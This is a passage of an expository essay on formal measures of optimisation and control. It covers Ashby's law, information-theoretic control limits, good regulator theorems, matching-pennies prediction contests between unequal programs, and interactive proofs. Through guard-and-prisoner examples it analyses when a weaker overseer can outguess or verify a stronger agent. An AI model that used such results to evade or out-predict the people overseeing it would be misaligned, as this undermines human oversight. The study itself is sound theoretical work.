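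Optimisation power depends on preferences as well as physics. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, for example as waste heat. Total physical disorder hasn't fallen, so the operation is an achievement only because people care about the switch and not about the heat.

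Readers of the essay objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and that the measure ignores the number of attempts. For example, a program that tries every possibility finds the best one and gets the highest score. Yudkowsky did not equate these bits with intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". To remove the effect of luck, he also suggested judging plans instead of outcomes, by how few of the possible plans have an expected result at least as high. Someone who wins a lottery at million-to-one odds scores 20 bits by outcome, but her plan to buy a ticket was no better than the losers' plans.

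### The cost of searching, and agents that can break

Robert Chiș-Ciure and Michael Levin (2025) proposed a measure of efficiency, which optimisation power leaves out. Their search efficiency is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the effort random search needs to find a solution and the effort the organism needs. A score of 3 means that random search needs a thousand times as much effort. They applied the measure to amoebae that follow chemical gradients and to flatworms that regrow their heads in a barium solution, and both did far better than random search.

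A program that tries everything now scores low. The size of the problem still affects the score, because random search takes more steps as we add possibilities. If an organism takes 20 steps and random search takes 1,000, the organism scores 1.7, but if we describe the same problem so that random search takes a million steps, it scores 4.7. This doesn't change how two organisms rank on the same problem, since the one that takes fewer steps scores higher under either description. But the ranking can change with the resource we measure. If A takes half as long as B but uses three times as much energy, A is the more efficient searcher by time and B by energy.

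*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, addresses a different gap. The Legg–Hutter measure treats the agent as separate from its environment, so nothing that happens there can damage it. This is a serious omission for a principle about conflict, in which one side may unplug the other. Kosoy instead treats the agent as part of the universe, such as the program in a robot's computer, and scores the program by how well a chosen goal is met when that part of the universe contains it. The score is an average over universes that have behaved for some time as a tentative model of physics predicts.

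The score depends on what "when" means. If we look at the universes that contain the program, it can score well because it tends to occur in fortunate ones. If we imagine someone inserting it from outside, that advantage disappears, but the measure then favours agents that do badly when others have predicted their choices and prepared for them. Kosoy offers a third version that avoids both problems, but it only identifies a maximally intelligent agent. She leaves open whether such an agent exists and how to score any other, so this version can't yet rank agents.

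### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist Ashby looked for a limit on control instead of a score. In 1956 he described a game, quoted in *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 12* (2020), between a disturbance D and a regulator R. D chooses a row of a table, then R, who has seen the choice, picks a column. R wins if the cell where they meet contains an *a*. *Ashby Ch 11* reproduces a small table of this kind:

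| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, R has no winning answer to 3 and can at best limit the outcomes to two.

No letter appears twice in a column, so each response sends different disturbances to different outcomes. The law of requisite variety applies to every table with this property. Suppose there are 12 disturbances and three responses. Whatever rule R follows, it must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, because using each response three times would cover only nine. Those four disturbances lead to four different outcomes, so there are always at least four outcomes. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of about 3.6, the responses have about 1.6, and the outcomes have at least 2.

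*The Law of Requisite Variety* stresses that this is a bound, so a regulator with enough responses can still choose badly and leave all 12 outcomes. The bound also depends on the condition on the columns. A thick wall responds the same way to rain, wind and snow, and the room behind it stays dry in all three. Its column contains the same letter three times, so one response is enough.

### What a bit of information can buy

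Ashby noticed that his law resembled a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much noise a correction channel can remove. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, by the physicists Touchette and Lloyd, made the connection between information and control more exact. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 3 bits for a system equally likely to be in any of eight states and zero for one whose state is certain. They showed that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without observing the system.

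Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller in another room can flip the switch or leave it alone. Without seeing the lamp, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty. If it can see the lamp, it has one bit of information and can ensure the lamp ends up off. If it misreads the lamp 10% of the time, it has only 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of entropy. A master switch that turned the lamp off whatever its state would remove the whole bit, and the controller would need no information about the lamp to use it.

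The blind part of the bound must be defined carefully. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in any of four states. Action P moves it to state 1 if it was in 1 or 2 and otherwise leaves it alone. Action Q moves it to state 1 if it was in 3 or 4, but moves it from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. Either action, taken blindly, removes half a bit of uncertainty. A controller that learns which pair the machine is in can pick the action that always ends in state 1, which removes 2 bits. One bit of information therefore seems to let the controller remove one and a half bits more than a blind action does. The later *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* avoids this by defining the blind part as the most that any action can remove from any starting distribution. That is one bit here, reached when the machine is known to be in state 1 or 2, so the limit is the 2 bits that the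 controller removes.

The guarantee is weaker for a long contest, which involves many rounds of observing and acting. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) points out that the multi-step version shows only that at least one strategy obeys the limit. Other strategies may exceed it, because the formula leaves out what the controller remembers from earlier steps.

A controller can also remove entropy without achieving its goal. If its view of the lamp is always wrong, it still removes the full bit, but the lamp always ends up on instead of off. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as only a prerequisite for control. Yudkowsky's measure is better in this respect, because that controller would score no bits on it.

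### Must a good controller contain a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) appears to prove that control requires a model of the system as well as information about it. The paper defines a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same event with two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could make the distribution of outcomes more uneven by using one response more often and the other less. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can always use just one of them without changing the outcomes. Its responses are then a function of the system's events, and Conant and Ashby call such a function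 a model.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, because they choose at random between equally good responses, and call these unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the more damaging criticism that the function from the system's states to the regulator's responses may be constant. For example, a doorstop that holds a door still in every wind would count as a model of the wind, even though it responds to every gust in the same way.

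*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement that covers more cases. If an agent and its environment can together stay in a set of good states indefinitely, an observer can always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensory input. These beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the doorstop, and they depend partly on who is observing. The theorem doesn't distinguish intelligent controllers from simple ones.

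Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by making the stronger assumption that the agent can achieve many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. Anyone who can see how the agent acts when given different goals can then work out the environment's probabilities to within a known error.

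The method resembles offering someone a series of bets. Suppose a lever opens a hatch 70% of the time, and the robot will pull it ten times. We give the robot a goal it can meet either by having the hatch open more than six times or by having it open at most six times, and we design the task so that its first action shows which outcome it is aiming for. A perfect agent aims for more than six, which has a 65% chance. If we raise the dividing line to seven, it aims for at most seven, which has a 62% chance. We can infer from this switch that the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time, and more pulls would narrow the range.

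For an imperfect agent the range is wider. If the true probability is one half and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.1 for goals with 51 subgoals and 0.03 for goals with 501. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. They also prove that an agent that only pursues immediate results can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities.

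The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly see. According to the paper, the best policies don't depend on the probabilities when every state looks the same, and the goals in the original proof only require telling which of two events is more likely when moving at random, not moving intelligently around the world. The agent may therefore be less capable than the word "general" suggests.

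### Keeping the future open

Two other proposals try to derive intelligent behaviour from a single physical principle. Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer (2013) proposed that an intelligent system behaves as if a force, which they call a causal entropic force, pushed it towards states from which many different futures are possible. The force points in the direction in which the entropy of the system's possible paths over some future period rises fastest, and its strength is proportional to the rate of that rise. Ordinary entropic forces, such as the pull of a stretched rubber band, depend instead on how many arrangements are possible now.

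Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force on several simple systems. A particle in a box drifted to the middle. A cart that could roll back and forth swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced, since a balanced pole can easily move to many other positions. A disk used a second disk to knock a third out of a tube that the first was too wide to enter, and in another simulation two disks worked together to pull an object within reach. The same rule produced balancing, tool use and cooperation, though nobody had given these systems a goal.

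The main objection is that this force doesn't occur in nature. A real pole falls over unless something works out which movements will keep it up, and in the simulations a computer did that by estimating the possible futures. The rule describes what to do with a model of the future but doesn't explain how a physical system gets one. The physicist Hilbert Kappen also argued in 2013 that if time advances in steps and the random noise is the same in every state, the path entropy is the same everywhere and the force is zero.

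Keeping options open is also a poor description of many goals. A chess player who forces checkmate ends the game and has no moves left. The action that keeps the most options open can also depend on how far ahead one chooses to look. A climber who looks ten minutes ahead may stay on an open ridge with many paths, while one who looks ten hours ahead goes down to a hut before nightfall.

### The free energy principle

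The neuroscientist Karl Friston argues that anything that persists must keep its surprise low over time. He uses "surprise" to mean how improbable an observation is. A fish that is still alive has spent nearly all its time in water, so finding itself on dry land would be highly surprising in this sense.

An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because that would require considering every possible cause of what it senses. Friston's central equation therefore uses a substitute called free energy, which is the surprise of an observation plus the gap between the organism's beliefs about its causes and the beliefs that correct statistical reasoning would give. If an observation has a probability of one in eight, its surprise is 3 bits, and if the gap is 1 bit, the free energy is 4 bits. The gap can't be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. An organism can reduce free energy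 by improving its beliefs, which is perception, or by acting to bring about observations it expects.

The free-energy principle has produced working models. In 2009 Friston and colleagues simulated a car in a valley whose engine was too weak to climb straight out. They gave the car no reward, only an expectation that it would be at a certain point on the slope, and it learned to roll backwards to gain speed. In 2023 Takuya Isomura and colleagues stimulated cultured rat neurons with mixtures of two signals, fitted a free-energy model to the early responses, and used it to predict how the responses would develop.

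A well-known objection to the free energy principle is that an organism could avoid surprise by staying in a dark, quiet room. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the organism expects, and an animal that expects food and company would find the room very surprising. This answers the objection but makes the principle hard to test, because we can explain any behaviour by attributing the right expectations to the organism. Friston accepts that the principle itself can't be falsified and compares it to principles of mechanics, which only make testable predictions once someone adds a specific model. In 2021, Martin Biehl and colleagues published counterexamples to some of the principle's mathematical steps.

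We can't rank minds by how low their free energy is, either. A bat that expects complicated surroundings may have more surprise to deal with than a limpet that expects only rock and tide, but nobody would call the limpet more intelligent for that. Each animal's score measures how well it fits its own expectations, so the two scores lack the common scale that temperatures have.

### Adding a second party

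We can calculate optimisation power for both sides of a contest, but the result only restates who got their way. Suppose A and B rank eight outcomes in opposite orders. If A's favourite happens, A has 3 bits and B has none. We can't know these scores until the contest is over. We could use scores from earlier tasks instead, but no theorem connects them to the outcome of the next contest. Search efficiency has the same limitation, and it also assumes that the solution stays fixed while the organism searches.

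The physical proposals don't compare opponents. Two animals can each keep their free energy low for years before one eats the other, and the free energy principle doesn't predict which one will be eaten. Wissner-Gross and Freer's two disks had a common interest, but their rule doesn't determine which agent succeeds when one can keep its options open only by closing off the other's.

Conant and Ashby treat the system as the regulator's opponent, but this opponent has no goals and its events follow fixed probabilities. The theorem by Richens and colleagues covers an opponent only if its behaviour depends only on the visible state and the agent's action, in a way that never changes. In that case, the policy of an agent that can steer the opponent to many different outcomes must contain an accurate model of how the opponent behaves. This partly supports the idea that we can't fully control a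 mind we can't predict. However, the theorem doesn't apply to a jailer, who has only one aim, and even when it does apply, the agent may still know little about the opponent's rarest moves. An opponent that learns violates the assumption of fixed probabilities, so analysing one requires a different kind of theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound implies that a party in a conflict can leave its opponent with little more than blind actions by hiding its state. Blind actions can still be very effective, as in the example of the master switch.

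Ashby's law comes closest to a general principle, because its game has two players and its bound holds however cleverly the regulator, R, plays. For example, a prisoner might have 12 escape plans and a guard three responses. If no response leads to the same result for two different plans, each response can stop at most one plan, so at least nine would succeed. The disturbance in Ashby's game has no aims, but a prisoner who knows which plans would succeed can choose one. The prisoner's advantage comes from the number of plans, though, and dice could pick among them as well as a genius could. If one response, such as locking a door, stops many plans, that condition no longer holds and the guard may need only that response.

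## Proving who wins when computing power is unequal

Ashby's law limits what a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses, but it doesn't cover two opponents who each try to guess what the other will do. The simplest model of that situation is the game of matching pennies. In each round, two players, a predictor and an evader, choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ.

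### Zero-sum games and mixed strategies

If the loser of each round gives the winner a point, matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. No single choice is safe, because an evader who always plays 1 loses every round to a predictor who knows it. The evader can protect herself with a mixed strategy, choosing her moves at random with fixed probabilities. If she tosses a fair coin, she wins half the rounds on average whatever the predictor does, and he can guarantee himself half the same way. Brand and Dowe (2016) note in *The IMP game* that this pair of strategies is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

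An even mix isn't always best. Suppose the evader loses 2 points for a match on 1, loses 1 point for a match on 0, and gains 1 point for a mismatch. Her best strategy is to play 1 with a probability of 40%, which loses her an average of 0.2 points a round whichever bit the predictor chooses. This average is called the value of the game. If the predictor always knew her choice in advance, she could do no better than play 0 and lose 1 point a round. Predicting her is therefore worth at most 0.8 points a round if she plays well, and nothing while her choices are truly random. In ordinary matching pennies, the evader averages 0 with her best strategy and −1 if the predictor always knows her choice.

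### Simulating every possible opponent

A program with no source of randomness always makes the same move after the same history, so an opponent with enough computing power may be able to work out what it will do. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), Hibbard proved that computing power can then decide the game. The players are programs that see all of each other's earlier moves. Choose any limit on computing time that a program can calculate, such as 1,000 steps in the tenth round and a million in the hundredth. There is a predictor that makes only finitely many errors against any evader that keeps within the limit, and then wins every round. It works as follows:

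1. Before each round, it lists every program up to a certain length, which increases by one bit a round.
2. It runs each program for as long as the limit allows, giving it the predictions that the real evader has seen.
3. It sets aside the programs that are too slow or that would have made different moves from the evader's.
4. It predicts the move of the first program left on the list.

The evader's own program eventually joins the list and stays there, because it always matches itself. After that, only programs ahead of it can cause errors. Each can cause at most one, because a wrong prediction shows that it isn't the evader, so if 499 programs are ahead, the predictor makes at most 499 more errors. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) corrected a small mistake in how Hibbard had defined the time limit. An evader's speed can depend on its opponent's moves,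 so they use its slowest response to any history of a given length.

The same method works for the evader. It simulates every predictor that runs within the limit, works out the next prediction and plays the opposite bit. The winner must use more computing time than its opponent's limit. If a predictor could run this method within the limit, an evader could too, and each would be certain to beat the other in nearly every round, which is impossible.

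The amount of extra computing is enormous. By round 100 the list contains more than 10³⁰ programs, and a computer that ran a billion billion of them a second would need about 80,000 years for that round alone. By round 400 the number of programs exceeds 10¹²⁰, which Hibbard cites as an estimate of the maximum number of elementary operations the universe can have performed in its history. The theorem also guarantees only that a winning program exists. A predictor that always answers 1 loses every round to an evader that always plays 0, even if the predictor runs on the fastest computer in the world.

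Hibbard therefore also ran experiments with modest resources. His predictor and evader each learned the other's habits by recording them in a lookup table, and the size of the table stood for computing power. The tables started at equal sizes, and each player's table grew after a win and shrank after a loss. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and kept them, though Hibbard could stabilise the game by making both players choose at random more often. This is evidence that the contest is unstable when winners gain resources from losers. We can't tell from it how often a player with, for example, twice as large a table would win if the sizes stayed fixed.

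### What a coin changes

Suppose the evader repeats 0, 1, 1 forever, and the predictor's list begins with "always 0", then "repeat 0, 1", then "repeat 0, 1, 1". The first program predicts round 1 correctly but fails in round 2, when the evader plays 1. The second program predicts 0 for round 3 and also fails. The third is right from round 4 on, so the predictor wins 998 of the first 1,000 rounds.

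If the evader tosses a fair coin each round, the predictor can still find programs that match the past, but they predict the next toss correctly only half the time. The predictor will win about 500 of 1,000 rounds, usually between 468 and 532. Hibbard acknowledges this limit. The evader can't win more than half the rounds on average either, even against an opponent who always plays 1.

Most computers imitate randomness with a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a stream of irregular bits. Hibbard points out that an opponent with enough computing power can defeat this. If the seed has 20 bits, the opponent has about a million possible streams to search. Each round typically rules out half of the wrong ones, so the opponent can usually identify the right stream after 20 or 30 rounds. With a 200-bit seed, the search would have to cover about 10⁶⁰ streams. A player without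 a source of true randomness may still be safe, but only against opponents who can't carry out the search.

### Why a powerful predictor must be complex

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any predictor, another program can generate a sequence by repeatedly running a copy of the predictor on the sequence so far and adding the opposite of its prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because the instructions for reversing a bit have a fixed length.

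A predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to a million bits must have a complexity of about a million bits. If it were much simpler, a program that outputs the opposite of each of its predictions would be simple too, and would produce a sequence the predictor is supposed to learn but always gets wrong. Legg proves this for predictors with unlimited time and data. A similar result holds when complexity includes computing time, because reversing a bit takes almost no time. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an opponent can estimate which bit the predictor is more likely to choose and play the other, so the predictor does no better than chance.

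Zhu and Kinzel (1998), in *Anti-Predictable Sequences*, found that if a predictor beats chance by some margin on one sequence, it falls short of chance by the same margin on another sequence that is no more complicated than the first.

But a complex opponent isn't necessarily hard to predict. Legg gives the example of a sequence that starts with a long irregular string and continues with zeros forever. The string can be as complex as we like, but a program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right every time. A mind could similarly contain a huge amount of information and still be easy to predict in a particular contest.

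Legg's construction also suggests that knowing the opponent's program can replace an enormous advantage in computing power. Hibbard's evader has to search through all possible predictors, but an evader with a copy of its opponent only has to run that copy and reverse the answer. It wins from the first round and needs only slightly more computing time than the predictor.

### Measures based on the prediction game

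In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard used the game to define a measure of intelligence. He arranged evaders in successive levels that allow more and more computing time. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. This avoids a problem he saw in the Legg–Hutter measure, which gives most of the credit for easy environments. His measure also ignores errors agents make while still learning.

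A second version uses finite-state machines (finite automata), which are always in one of a fixed number of states. A machine's state determines its next move, and its opponent's move then determines which state the machine enters. Level *m* contains all evaders with up to *m* states. If two agents reach the same level, the one that stops making errors sooner ranks higher. No finite-state machine can predict every evader, so each has a finite score.

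Alexander and Hibbard point out that the list of time limits in the first version is somewhat arbitrary. They propose other ways to measure how fast an evader's computing time grows, some of which only sort agents into classes. They also prove that no program can always tell which of two predictors has the higher score on the original measure. For any program M, we can build a predictor that answers 1 until M stops running, then behaves like a much better predictor. If M eventually stops, this predictor scores higher than one that always answers 1; otherwise, their scores are equal. A program that could always compare two predictors' scores could therefore determine whether M stops, which no program can do for every M.

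These measures have a clearer link to outcomes than most. A predictor that scores 10 on the finite-state measure will eventually win every round against any evader with ten states or fewer. But the score doesn't measure how hard the agent itself is to predict. If A scores 10 and B scores 3, B may still have a million states and contain a copy of A that it uses only for evasion, and A would then lose to B every time. The scoring is also harsh, because a predictor that fails against the evader that always plays 0 scores zero even if it can predict all the others. Alexander and Hibbard suggest scoring an advanced AI system by telling it to play the predictor, though they acknowledge that it might be poor at this game but very intelligent at other things.

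### How large the advantage must be

Hibbard's theorem doesn't establish how small an advantage in computing power is enough to win. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, found a more exact answer by having each player use a finite automaton, whose size is its number of states. A player may choose the automaton at random before the game, but the automaton then follows fixed rules. Each player's payoff is its long-run average per round.

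Suppose the smaller automaton has *n* states and the larger has Q(*n*). Ben-Porath's main theorem is that if the logarithm of Q(*n*), divided by *n*, approaches zero as *n* grows, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. This condition holds even if the larger automaton has *n*¹⁰⁰ states. In matching pennies, the larger automaton's share of wins then approaches one half, so its extra size gains it almost nothing. He also proved that a large enough automaton can hold the smaller one to the payoff of a player whose moves are known in advance, which in matching pennies means losing nearly every round.

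The smaller player defends itself by choosing *n* bits at random before the game and repeating them forever. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the larger automaton has a million states. Each time the pattern restarts, the larger automaton's current state determines how it will guess the next 1,000 bits. Starting from any one state, the chance of guessing at least 600 of 1,000 random bits correctly is about 1.4 in ten billion. The chance that any of the million states does this well is therefore below about 1 in 7,000. To have a good chance that at least one state does this well, the larger automaton needs a number of states that grows exponentially with *n*.

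The theorem describes what happens as both automata become large, so a small advantage could still help when both are small. For example, an automaton with one state can only play the same bit forever. An opponent with two states can guess 0 and switch permanently to 1 if that fails, so it loses at most one round.

*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) later proved that about 2ⁿ states, multiplied by a power of *n*, are enough for an automaton to win all but finitely many rounds of matching pennies against every automaton with *n* states. It also proved that about 2ⁿ states are necessary. Once the larger automaton is winning every round, it only needs to know what its opponent does after losing, so it doesn't have to identify the opponent completely. For opponents with ten states, this reduces about 10²⁴ possible automata to at most 20,480 patterns of behaviour.

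According to Neyman and Spencer's *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008), a player with 2.001ⁿ states can win almost every round when *n* is large, and one with 1.999ⁿ does nearly as well, so there is no sudden jump at 2ⁿ. They leave open how well the larger player can do when its size grows exponentially but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

An exponentially larger automaton can still be small when measured in memory. A memory of *b* bits can be in 2ᵇ states, so an automaton with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states needs only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. If its opponent repeats a 1,000-bit pattern, the automaton can record the pattern the first time and play it back. The larger player therefore needs enough memory to record the pattern built into its opponent. This resembles Legg's result that a predictor must contain about as much information as the most complex sequence it has to learn.

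The larger player's advantage also depends on the length of the contest. Neyman and Spencer haven't calculated how long the larger player takes to outguess the smaller one. They report that a player with no limit on size gains the full benefit if the number of rounds is much greater than *n* log *n*, where *n* is the opponent's number of states. For an opponent with 1,000 states, that is about 10,000 rounds. Neyman conjectured that the unlimited player gains almost nothing if there are far fewer rounds than *n* log *n*.

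### When copying is easier than avoiding

Brand and Dowe remove the limits on size and time. In their version of the game, each player chooses a computer program, perhaps at random, and the program's only input is its round-by-round record of wins and losses. They first restrict the game to programs that always produce an answer, and prove that the game then has no equilibrium.

Suppose the evader chooses from an infinite list of programs. However she spreads her probabilities, nearly all of the total must fall on finitely many programs, say 99% on the first million. The predictor can build those million into his own program, follow the first until it makes an error, then move to the second, and so on. With 99% probability, he makes fewer than a million errors and then wins forever. But if the evader knew how he chose his program, she could do the same to him. The advantage goes to whoever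 can respond to the other's choice, as in a contest to name the higher number.

If programs are allowed to run forever without answering, and no answer counts as 0, one predictor beats every evader. It goes through a list of all programs, simulates the current one, and moves to the next after each error. If the program it is simulating never answers, the predictor never answers either, so the two match. An evader can't use the same method to beat every predictor, because it would have to answer 1 whenever the predictor runs forever, and no program can always determine when that will happen.

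This result shows that one side can have a decisive advantage without more computing power. The predictor and the evader run on the same kind of machine, and the predictor wins because copying is easier than avoiding. Nobody could hold this contest in practice, because no referee could score a round in which a program runs forever.

### Why two devices cannot both predict each other

David Wolpert found a limit on inference that doesn't depend on how computers work. It applies to anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions, such as a computer or a scientist with instruments. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives his theorem that two such devices can't both infer each other's answers if they are distinguishable, meaning that any way of setting up one is compatible with any way of setting up the other.

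We can see why by asking the first device whether the second will answer yes, and the second whether the first will answer no. Suppose both are right. If the first answers yes, the second answers yes, which means that the first answers no. If the first answers no, the second also answers no, which means that the first doesn't answer no. Both cases are contradictions, so at least one device must be wrong. The theorem rules out only predictions that are always right, so both devices could still be right most of the time.

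*Physical limits of inference* (2007) shows that every device has some yes-or-no fact that it can't infer, even if it can calculate things that no ordinary computer can. It also shows that inference is not always transitive, so one device may be able to infer a second, and the second a third, even if the first can't infer the third.

The essay *more on predicting agents* proposes comparing two agents' intelligence by whether one can predict the other. This doesn't give a consistent ranking if A can predict B and B can predict C, but A can't predict C. Wolpert's theorem shows that at most one of two distinguishable agents can predict the other perfectly, but it's possible that neither can. A commenter on the essay objects that nothing would count as more intelligent than a true random number generator, because nothing can predict it. The same commenter points out that predicting an opponent's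 choice doesn't guarantee making a better one. Alice may foresee exactly what Bob will do and still lose because she wrongly thinks her own plan is better.

### When the better predictor has to give way

In a zero-sum game, the ability to predict an opponent can't hurt a player who uses it well. It can hurt when both players want to avoid the same outcome, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or drive on.

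| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drives on | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 0 each |

If B knows that A will drive on whatever happens, B does best to swerve and get 1 instead of 0. A then gets 4, the best possible result, because B can predict A and nothing B does will change A's choice. In a forum discussion, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one participant observes that a rock on the accelerator can beat any intelligent driver. Another replies that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid.

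*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which the simpler player does have something to lose. A person and an AI system that can fully simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person has heard that the system is a very good predictor, so she writes 9. The system predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. She gets $9 and the system gets $1, even though the system is the better predictor.

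The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. One participant in the forum discussion works out a smaller version where each player asks for $1 or $2 and both are paid if the total is at most $3. Asking for $1 always earns $1, while asking for $2 earns $2 only if the opponent foresees it and asks for $1. Asking for $2 is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of that is above one half. The better the opponent is at predicting, the more the simple player can expect to gain.

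These examples depend less on low intelligence than on commitment. As another participant notes, the result would be the same if one player showed her number and left the room before the other chose. An intelligent player could make the same commitment if it could do so visibly and before its opponent. But if both players commit to 9, neither gets anything.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found something similar when computer programs learned to play Chicken. With simple learners, one ended up always driving on and the other always swerving, and small differences in their starting points decided which did which. More sophisticated learners, which took their opponent's learning into account, could push that opponent towards swerving. In one example, two learners of the same type got very unequal results, with one nearly always swerving and the other mostly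 driving on.

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied repeated games between a player limited to finite automata and a player with unlimited computing ability. The unlimited player has a strategy that is best whatever automaton it faces. In some games, the limited player can exploit this by choosing an automaton to which the unlimited player's best response is to give way, which Gilboa and Samet call blackmail. Blackmail doesn't work in zero-sum games, because whatever hurts one player helps the other, so neither can threaten mutual harm. In those games, the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton to what it could secure if its moves were known in advance.

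### The conditions for a provable advantage

Hibbard's theorem fits the general form of a principle with *p* equal to 1. The measure I is computing time, and G is matching pennies repeated forever between two deterministic programs. If A has enough time to simulate every program that runs within B's time limit, and A runs the right program, it wins all but finitely many rounds.

| Change in the conditions | Result for the stronger side |
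|---|---|
| B tosses a fair coin in every round | A wins half the rounds on average |
| A has *n*² states, B has *n*, and B chooses its pattern at random | A wins about half the rounds when *n* is large |
| B has a copy of A's program and enough time to run it | A loses every round |
| The game ends early | A may not have identified B yet |
| Both sides want to avoid the same outcome, and B visibly commits first | A may have to give way |

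A claim about unequal minds therefore needs to specify which resource is unequal, since computing time, memory and knowledge of the opponent's program have different effects. It also needs to state how large the difference is, whether the weaker side can act at random, and whether the two sides' interests are completely opposed.

Even when randomness is available, it only protects against being outguessed. Suppose a prison has ten exits and the guard can watch nine of them. A prisoner who picks an exit at random gets out 10% of the time, however intelligent the guard is. If he could predict her choice, he would stop her every time, so prediction adds at most ten percentage points to his success rate. The other 90 come from the number of exits he can watch.

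All these theorems also assume a fixed list of moves. The coin protects the evader because she and the predictor can each choose only 0 or 1, and neither can look at the other's coin or stop the game. A more intelligent guard might win by noticing that he can lock the tenth exit. That would change the game, and we can't use a theorem about matching pennies to estimate how likely he is to think of locking the exit.

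## Proving what a weak party can verify about a strong one

A party that can't outguess a much stronger one may still be able to check the stronger one's claims. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, has exact results about this for interactive proofs, conversations in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier can toss coins but has only polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the statement's length. For a statement of 1,000 symbols, it might have a million steps (1,000²), but not 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

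The verifier follows a fixed protocol, which must let a cooperative prover convince the verifier of a true statement and give any prover only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

### Showing that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of labelled points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. As Mathew, in *Interactive Proofs*, points out, a prover can easily show that two large graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling, but it is less obvious how to show that they aren't. Graphs with 50 points have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible relabellings, far too many to try. According to the lecture notes *IP = PSPACE*, nobody knows whether a short written proof always exists, but a short conversation is enough:

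1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to answer which graph it came from.

Suppose one graph is a ring of six points and the other is two separate triangles. Shuffling the labels can't turn a ring into triangles, so the prover answers correctly every time. If the prover is lying and both graphs are rings of six points, a shuffled copy of one is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of the other, so even a prover with unlimited power can only guess. It passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1 in 1,048,576. When the claim is true, the verifier ends up almost certain that the graphs differ, although it still couldn't tell them apart by itself.

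If A has far more computing power than B and tries to convince B that two isomorphic graphs are not isomorphic, B avoids being fooled with probability greater than 0.999999. This result has the general form of a principle, but it favours the weaker side.

### Shamir's theorem and the sum-check method

In December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a protocol for much harder questions. Thirteen days later Adi Shamir built on it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of those that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game in which the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the board. A computer can answer this by trying every line of play in turn and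 reusing the same memory, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. Shamir's theorem implies that a prover who knows the answer can convince a verifier who has time to examine only a tiny fraction of the lines.

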